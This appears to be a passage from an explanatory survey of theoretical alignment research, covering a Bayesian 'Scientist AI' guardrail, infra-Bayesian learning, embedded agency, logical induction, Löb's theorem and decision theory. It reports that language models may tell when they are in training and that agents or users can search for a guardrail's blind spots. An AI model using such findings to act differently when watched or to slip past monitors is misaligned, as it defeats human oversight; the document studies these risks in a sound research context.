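In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested this kind of consistency in seven ordinary language models. Some questions asked how likely a claim was, given reports from sources with known track records. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 that a source is careful, and probability 0.9 that the claim is true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its direct answer for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Across all the tasks with hidden variables, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points on average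 from the sum calculated this way from their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, even when Potash reworded the questions.

In every model, less consistent answers tended to be further from the truth, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. But even the consistent answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. A system that consistently reported what people would say could also pass this consistency test.

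### Learning causes and giving useful answers

Critics doubt that a system can learn much about causes without acting. As the example of the chemical plant's vent showed, several causal accounts can fit the same passive records. But the Predictor's data would include the results of other people's experiments, such as medical trials. Where those results don't settle a question, the posterior still assigns probability to the rival accounts. The 2025 proposal also describes how to use probabilistic predictions to design new experiments. People could carry these out and add the results to the data for a later version.

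One version's answers can affect what the next version learns. Bengio and colleagues allow this because no training run rewards a predictor for its influence on later data. Developers could still undo this protection by keeping the designs whose published forecasts turned out best, since that would select predictors for the effects of their forecasts.

Honest answers can also be dangerous. A truthful system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that involves building a powerful AI agent. The Predictor gives only probabilities, but a user could ask it about thousands of plans and carry out the one most likely to succeed. The user and the Predictor would together form an agent whose goal comes from the search. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues would allow only factual questions and forbid questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug.

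The guardrail should also catch dangerous plans if its designer has defined harm well. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But a user who searches for the most effective plan is applying the kind of optimization that finds gaps in a definition.

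Another worry is that companies will prefer agents because agents are more useful. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run programs and gather information while the Predictor only makes predictions. They also argue that contextualization adds information to the text without removing any, so a good Predictor could in principle do whatever a next-word predictor does, but they haven't tested this. Their design also rules out starting from an existing language model, which would have saved a lot of computation. A guardrail doesn't have to outperform the agents it checks at their own tasks, but it must be able to identify the dangers in their plans.

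### Tests and plans for agents

LawZero's research page describes one experiment, which tested existing language models rather than the Predictor. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often answer perfectly. One disturbance, dropout, is also a common training technique, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This ability would matter for any safety argument that assumes a system behaves the same way in training and in use.

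Bengio and colleagues propose further tests, such as checking whether a trained Predictor gives different answers to "x is true" and "someone said x" when it should. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agents built on the Predictor as a current direction of research. In the outline so far, an untrusted agent would propose actions, the Predictor would estimate the harm from each, and the scaffold would replace any that looked too risky with a cautious default. The agent and the scaffold would then contain the goals, and the Predictor would still have none. The safety theorem doesn't carry over here, because the argument for a small bound assumes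 that harmful mistakes can coincide only by chance, whereas an agent can search for a guardrail's mistakes.

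## What if none of the agent's hypotheses is true?

Training moves the Predictor in the previous section towards a Bayesian posterior, which can only divide belief among the hypotheses in the prior. If none of them is true, realizability fails, so the convergence theorems and the bounds on harm no longer apply. Statisticians call such a prior *misspecified*.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that watches coin tosses and considers only coins of fixed bias, all equally likely at the start. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives heads on the next toss a probability of

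(h + 1)/(n + 2)

If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it. But suppose the tosses alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails. The estimate then converges to 1/2, and the agent never notices the pattern because none of its hypotheses involves the order of the tosses. It can do worse than guessing at random. After each tail, it has seen one more tail than heads, so it considers tails slightly more likely, but the next toss is heads. If it wins $1 for a right guess, loses $1 for a wrong one and passes when the odds are exactly even, it loses $50 over 100 tosses.

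Another of Gelb's sequences has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, which then doesn't appear at all in the next run. Its estimate never settles, but its confidence keeps growing. After 20 runs, or about a million tosses, it is about 95% sure that the chance of tails is within 0.1 percentage points of 2/3, but the next million tosses are all heads.

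### The nearest hypothesis

Misspecification is less damaging when the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under some technical conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to the truth, meaning those from which the truth has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6 towards heads. The nearer one is 0.6, and after 100 tosses the evidence typically favours it by about 800 to 1. The agent will then value a ticket that pays $1 on heads at about 60 cents. If the ticket sells for 55 cents, the agent will keep buying it and lose 5 cents per toss on average, because further tosses tend to make it more confident in 0.6.

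Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that Bayesian predictions can be bad even when a good hypothesis is available. They fitted curves to simulated data using a model that assumed equal noise at every point, although about half of the points had no noise. The true curve was among the candidates, but as the data grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated curves. This can happen because an average of several bad hypotheses may fit the data better than any single hypothesis, and Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the hypotheses in that average. Their remedy was to slow the agent's learning by raising each likelihood to a power below 1.

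Gelb argues that misspecification is the normal case for an agent in the real world. An agent can't work with hypotheses that need more computation than it has, and an exact model of a world containing other agents and the agent itself would need more. A commenter objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. For example, an unknown function might report either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a single query about a fully connected network reveals which function it is. The reply was that such cases are rare, and that no class of hypotheses is likely to be easy to write down, feasible to learn and broad enough to include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and a designer who accepts it needs theorems that don't assume realizability.

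### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and say nothing about the rest. Each hypothesis is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that together represent a belief too vague for any single one. The set must also be closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The agent gives no probabilities to the members. It chooses the action a with the best worst case over the set K:

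maximize over a: min over P in K of E_P[U(a)]

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn has the named colour. People usually value the ticket less for the unknown urn, whether the colour is red or black. No single probability explains this, since the values of the red and black tickets for the unknown urn would then have to add up to $100. An agent that allows for any chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6 values each ticket at $40. The Dutch book from an earlier section doesn't work on this agent, because the agent would sell either ticket only for $60 or more.

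Now suppose the agent's hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 1, and it knows nothing about the rest. K contains every distribution under which bits 2, 4, 6 and so on are certain to be 1. In some of these distributions the odd bits are all 0, in others they are random, and in others no computer could predict them. With the same bets as in the coin example, the worst cases are:

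| Next bit | Guess 1 | Guess 0 | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered | $1 | −$1 | $0 |
| Odd-numbered | −$1 | −$1 | $0 |

The agent guesses 1 on the even bits and passes on the odd ones, so it gains $50 over 100 bits whatever the odd bits are. If 1 stands for heads, it gains $50 even on the alternating sequence on which the other agent lost $50.

A Bayesian could average all the distributions in K, but the result would be a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd bits. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they can use only hypotheses simple enough to compute.

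An infra-Bayesian agent can still have a prior over hypotheses. If hypothesis Kᵢ has weight wᵢ, the value of an action is

Σᵢ wᵢ × min over P in Kᵢ of E_P[U(a)]

The agent therefore averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. Realizability becomes the much weaker requirement that one of the credal sets contains the true distribution. This requirement can still fail, since a single 0 in an even-numbered position would make K false.

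The worst-case rule also protects the agent from an opponent who chooses the bets. In another of Gelb's examples, Bob, a Bayesian, thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely for each of two questions. Omega, who can predict both the answers and Bob's guesses, picks which question to ask. Bob gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, so Bob wins only if he would be right on both, which has a 1/4 chance. On average, he loses 47.5 cents (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475). An infra-Bayesian agent can allow for every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Every bet then has a negative expected result in the worst case, so the agent declines.

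### Why updating is difficult

The obvious way to update a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $90 if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and wins $90 if it correctly guesses whether the ball is red or black.

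| Guess after "not yellow" | Worst case before the draw | Worst case after updating each distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $60 | $0 |
| Red | $30 | $30 |

Before the draw, a plan to guess black is worth $60 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, because it wins on all 60 of them. A plan to guess red might win only on the 30 red balls. But once the agent hears "not yellow", its worst case for black is that the urn never held any black balls. It therefore switches to red, even though its plan already allowed for this news.

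The switch happens because the updated distributions no longer record what the agent would have won on yellow. If the urn held few black balls, it held many yellow ones, and the plan would have done well through them. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach a number b to each distribution, which records the value of outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. They also keep the original probabilities m of the remaining outcomes instead of immediately rescaling them to add up to one. After the agent observes event L, the update is

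(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + expected utility under m from outcomes outside L)

If the urn held y yellow balls, b is y dollars. Guessing black is then worth (60 − y) + y = $60, and guessing red is worth 30 + y dollars, which is $30 at worst, so the agent keeps to its plan. The update ends by rescaling the whole set, which doesn't change the ranking of actions. When each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in economics in 1993. One drawback is that b depends on the utility function, so the agent can no longer update its beliefs without using that function.

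### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies bandit problems in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round, nature may choose any distribution from that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, suppose a city sets its traffic lights each day. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. A hypothesis in this problem specifies the average number of trips but not how they are split.

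The benchmark is the best reward that the agent could guarantee in each round if it knew the credal sets. Over N rounds,

regret = N × (max over arms x of min over P in H(x) of E_P[r]) − worst-case expected total reward

where H(x) is the true credal set for arm x and r is the reward. For hypotheses with a certain linear structure, Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If the hypotheses are separated by a clear gap, regret grows only logarithmically. The structure matters, because hypotheses that merely set a minimum for an arm's average reward often have poor regret bounds when the agent sees nothing but its reward.

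In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend this to a much wider class of problems. They measure how much reward an agent may have to give up to distinguish between hypotheses, and use this to largely determine when regret can grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1, where T is the number of rounds. Their learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money when the market's forecasts conflict with it. An extra, pessimistic bettor makes money when the market overestimates rewards. This bettor is needed because a vague hypothesis can't correct every error. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high.

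A round can also be a whole episode of several steps. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about

H × √(S³ × A × T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, the bound on the average loss per episode falls to 0.1 only after about 50 million episodes, on a scale where an episode's total reward is around 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). They don't know whether any efficient algorithm can achieve the new rate.

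In each of these problems, the agent has the same choices in every round, so the bounds don't cover a mistake that permanently removes its options, such as pressing the wrong button in the two-button example from the first section.

### Bandits with a trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments with a working infra-Bayesian agent. Given a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues then had it choose between two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change arbitrarily at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior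 chose the first arm and could average only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led the Bayesian agent to the second arm.

Another test included a possible catastrophe. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of -1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 99% or 1%.

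| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

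These regrets are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent was therefore giving up almost all of the available gain in safe worlds. The percentiles also don't reflect the Bayesian agent's losses in rare risky worlds. But when 1% of worlds are risky, pulling the trapped arm 100 times in each of them would add only about 9.6 to its average regret, much less than the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 40.

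The experiment shows the danger of a bad prior more than the danger of a missing hypothesis. The losing Bayesian agent considered the risky world but gave it a probability of only 1%. With these payoffs, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid that arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. In a separate test on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor anticipates the agent's choice, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy, but it knew all the rules, so it had nothing to learn. The program handles only small problems in which the state never changes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

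### From learning theory to aligned AI

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's larger research programme, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes. The programme aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular design is aligned. It starts from AIXI and tries to remove AIXI's unrealistic features, including unlimited computation and a utility function that depends only on what the agent observes.

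Kosoy's main candidate for an aligned design is *Physicalist Superimitation*, in which a machine works out what its user wants and helps to bring it about. The machine first needs a way to find the user in its model of the physical world. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define hypotheses that each cover both physical states and computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. Those computations would include people and machines.

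The machine would then use a formal definition of agency to decide which computations are agents and what they want. Roughly, a program counts as pursuing a utility function if the function is simple and very few randomly generated policies would score as well on it. This excludes the trivial answer that a person wants to do exactly what they do, because a utility function that rewards only that behaviour takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself. It also excludes the opposite of the person's values, because their behaviour would score badly on it. Kosoy therefore disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. However, the definition itself assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

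*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls Physicalist Superimitation a hypothesized protocol. Kosoy and Appel have proved mathematical properties of the bridge transform, and the regret bounds show that agents can learn from some incomplete hypotheses. No theorem yet shows that a machine would identify the right user, infer the right values or act on them safely. Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, includes agents that can reason about their own thinking among current research topics, partly because such agents might learn to avoid irreversible mistakes.

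### Pessimism and practicality

The most common worry about worst-case reasoning is that it makes an agent too cautious. If a credal set allows any action to end in the same disaster, every action has the same worst case and the rule gives no guidance. Appel and Kosoy reply that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses will do better when the environment allows it. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent's average reward will approach or exceed the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. For example, if every bit is 1, an agent that also considers the hypothesis "all bits are 1" can learn to bet on the odd bits too.

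This answers the objection when the agent has a more precise hypothesis that is also true, but the agent must be willing to test it. The algorithm in Kosoy's thesis assumes the worst within each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It acts on the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward until the data narrow the choice. In the trap experiment, an agent with separate "safe" and "risky" hypotheses would have a reason to try the dangerous arm. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided it because Aryal and colleagues had put both possibilities into one credal set, which also kept the agent from benefiting from that arm in safe worlds. A designer still has to decide which dangers the agent may investigate and which it must always guard against.

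The theory is also far from how developers build current systems. A language model has no explicit list of credal sets. A developer could add some pessimism to its training, but the regret bounds wouldn't apply to the result. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a technique that might make larger problems manageable. The agent merges many detailed states into one and uses a credal set to represent the details this leaves out. It can then ignore those details and still have a guarantee about the original problem.

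Kosoy doesn't think making language-model agents safer is a viable route to alignment, and believes researchers need a theory of agents before they can tell which designs are promising. That is a reason to develop the theory, but not evidence that the theory will be ready before such systems are. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time.

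## What if the agent is part of the world it reasons about?

Most of the theorems so far treat the agent as separate from its environment. The two exchange actions and observations, but nothing in the environment can read, copy or alter the agent's reasoning. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. They contrast him with Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, which may contain copies of her, and she is made of parts that she or someone else could modify.

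A real AI system, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about. This makes it harder for the system to model itself, to reason about facts it hasn't had time to work out, to trust its successors, and to choose well when others can predict its choice.

### Worlds that contain the agent

AIXI considers every world that a program can simulate, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so realizability fails when the two interact. An agent that could run on a real computer has the same problem on a smaller scale, as Gelb's argument about computation in the previous section implies.

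Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. They want a class of policies that is large enough to be interesting and that contains a best response for any agent unsure which policies in the class the other players follow. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that works. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a fixed step or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also in the class. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Adding the new best response changes what the other player should expect, which changes that player's best response, and so on.

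Their solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query about one another. A program can query whether any program, including one that uses the oracle, outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

The random answers avoid a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle is allowed to give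 either answer.

Leike and colleagues prove that the class of all worlds computable by programs with such an oracle includes worlds inhabited by Bayesian agents that use this same class as their hypotheses. An agent can therefore give positive prior weight to a world that contains agents as powerful as itself. They also prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, so a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough.

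An agent can act badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses. In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first wins when the coins match and the second wins when they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the second wins a third of the time when it could win every round. Neither changes its routine, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any change probably leads to zero reward forever. Agents that use Thompson sampling learn to respond almost optimally to each other, but they have to explore, which can be fatal.

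Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, repaired gaps in this work and extended it. They proved that ordinary Bayesian players also converge to nearly best responses if they know the rules and play the same game repeatedly. They also studied Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of planning them and picks the current action that looks best given those predictions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI had assumed that the agent's true policy was among those it considered, and Wyeth and colleagues constructed a class of policies for which this is true. They find the assumption that all players share the same oracle hard to justify, but consider it sensible for a single agent that predicts itself.

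Without an oracle, self-prediction is less reliable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study "joint AIXI", which applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole record of actions and observations. Even in a world where each observation just repeats the action before it, for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident about the next observation.

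The remaining doubt is whether another observation will come, since the Solomonoff prior assigns some probability to programs that stop producing output. If the agent rescales its predictions to remove this doubt, it eventually learns any deterministic world that keeps producing observations. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to worlds with randomness, though they think it unlikely. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the troublesome sequences.

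Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine self-prediction with an oracle in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, a program that generates the agent's actions along with everything else. Programs in these universes can consult the same predictor that the agent uses, called a reflective universal inductor. The researchers prove that such a predictor exists and that agents using it learn to predict one another. But all the agents must share one oracle and one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Dogmatic beliefs may also become harder to correct, because an agent can treat its own decision to try something new as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

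None of these agents could run on a real computer. If no practical agent's hypotheses can include its equals, realizability fails in any world that contains copies of the agent, and the bounds on harm and the mentor-based guarantees from earlier sections do not apply there.

### Facts the agent has not worked out

The probability axioms require an agent to be certain of every logical truth. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing an intricate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. According to probability theory, an agent that knows exactly how the machine works must also know which chute the ball will come out of. A real agent might know the design and still need hours to work out the answer.

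*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a logical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2.

Their alternative treats probabilities as prices, as the Dutch book argument does, but in a market that trades every day. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and anyone can trade it with the agent at that day's price. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The traders' strategies are computable in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps in the computation on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

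A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. This weakens the Dutch book test, because the agent has to withstand only bookmakers who can compute their bets efficiently.

Suppose a program outputs a single number, and the market prices "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at 60 cents each. As with the overpriced rain tickets in the Dutch book example, a trader can sell both shares for a sure profit, without running the program. If the market kept making this kind of mistake, the trader could repeat the trade forever. The prices of such pairs must therefore eventually add up to no more than about $1, even for programs nobody has had time to run.

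The same reasoning applies to statistical patterns. If the market kept charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader could sell those shares and pay out on about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents each. It could limit its losses by keeping its early bets small. Assuming no efficient method predicts the digits better, the price must approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates a growing collection of traders and searches each day for prices at which the traders can gain almost nothing as a group. The researchers call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and has no way to select the questions most worth computing. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on convergence time, so its beliefs about any particular question could stay wrong for a very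 long time.

Safety proofs depend on logical knowledge in ways that are easy to miss. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail calculates its ceiling on harm from the exact probability of harm under each plausible theory. Suppose the true theory includes the full code of a power grid's control software, which will cut power to a hospital if an agent disconnects a certain line. A guardrail without time to run the code might estimate the risk under this theory at 1%. The ceiling could then be 1% even though harm is certain. The guarantee would fail even though the true theory is in the plausible set, as the theorem requires.

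### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent that can rewrite itself may have to judge a successor more intelligent than itself. It can't work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent in any useful sense. So the agent must instead rely on a general argument about how the successor reasons.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It might reason that the successor is safe because the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, and whatever T proves safe really is safe.

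The problem is the claim that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Let P be the statement "this action is safe", and let □P mean "T proves P". The agent needs to prove □P → P for every action the successor might take. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955,

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

If T could prove this for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, so the agent's rule would permit anything. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction. In that case, T can prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent.

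One way around this *Löbian obstacle* is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that T's proofs are reliable, T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that T₁'s proofs are reliable, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the successor uses plain T and cannot approve another agent that uses T. Each successor's logic is weaker than its predecessor's, although successors were meant to be more capable.

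The agent could also try to prove something narrower, since Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving that a particular program obeys a particular rule. Soares and Fallenstein think existing verification methods could ensure that a military drone follows certain rules of engagement. They consider verifying an artificial military general that runs a whole war and invents its own strategies to be a different problem.

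A third possibility is to settle for high confidence instead of proof. A logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that its price for a sentence will be above 90 cents next year, it will value the sentence at about 90 cents or more now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as strong trust in its own reasoning process. This is encouraging because Soares and Fallenstein had reported that many such obstacles also arise in earlier probabilistic logics. But the trust covers only later beliefs produced by the same algorithm, not those of a new design, and it doesn't show that the successor will have the same goals.

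Without a solution, a proof that an agent accepts shutdown may not cover its successors, and Nayebi's multi-step theorem assumes that they inherit the original's utility function. People could check each successor using stronger axioms than the agent's, but the agent would have to wait for them to finish. Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification as an open problem for their framework.

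### Newcomb's problem

The expected-utility rule requires an agent to know what would happen if it took each action. How to work this out becomes controversial when someone else can predict the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and, in this example, is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes.

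*Evidential* decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. *Causal* decision theory counts only what the choice can cause, and the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. The table assumes that the causal agent starts out 50% sure that the opaque box is full.

| Choice | If the opaque box is full | If it is empty | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
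| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agent takes one box, and the causal agent takes both. The causal agent would take both even if the 50% were changed, because taking both is always worth $1,000 more. On average, though, agents who take one box leave with $990,000, compared with $11,000 for those who take both. The evidential agent would still take one box if the predictor were right only 51% of the time, since the break-even point is 50.05%. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people.

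Evidential decision theory also has problem cases. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a taste for coffee, and coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of having the gene, so an evidential agent might avoid it even though abstaining wouldn't improve its health. The usual defence is that once the agent has noticed its craving for coffee, it learns nothing more about its genes by drinking a cup.

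A more realistic case for AI systems is an agent that meets its own copy. Suppose two copies each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal agent defects because it gets more by defecting whichever choice the copy makes, so both end up with 1. An evidential agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets 3. It still cooperates if it expects the other agent to make the same choice only 98% of the time, because cooperating is then worth 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 0 = 2.94 and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08.

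Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for embedded agents. They argue that causal decision theory is right for an agent that acts on the world from outside, but that an embedded agent's deliberation is an event in the universe it is predicting. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment. For example, a universe with two similar agents can have a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share code. The agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do.

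### Functional and updateless theories

*Functional* decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best results if the function returned it everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor's model of the agent. The agent therefore takes one box and cooperates with its copy. It also drinks the coffee, because the gene doesn't run the agent's decision function.

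The theory requires the agent to consider what would be true if a fixed function gave a different output than it does. This is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for answering such questions. Demski and Garrabrant show how badly a simple method can fail, using an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for a proof that it would get more money by taking the $5 than by taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

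Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's logic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. An agent that searches long enough will find that proof and take the $5.

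Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein describe work from 2014 on programs that can read each other's code before they play a game like the one between the copies. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so they do cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

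*Updateless* decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, has the agent choose a whole policy using its prior and then stick to it, without re-evaluating its options after each observation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays on tails, whereas an agent that sees tails, updates its beliefs and then chooses will refuse, because paying at that point only loses it $100.

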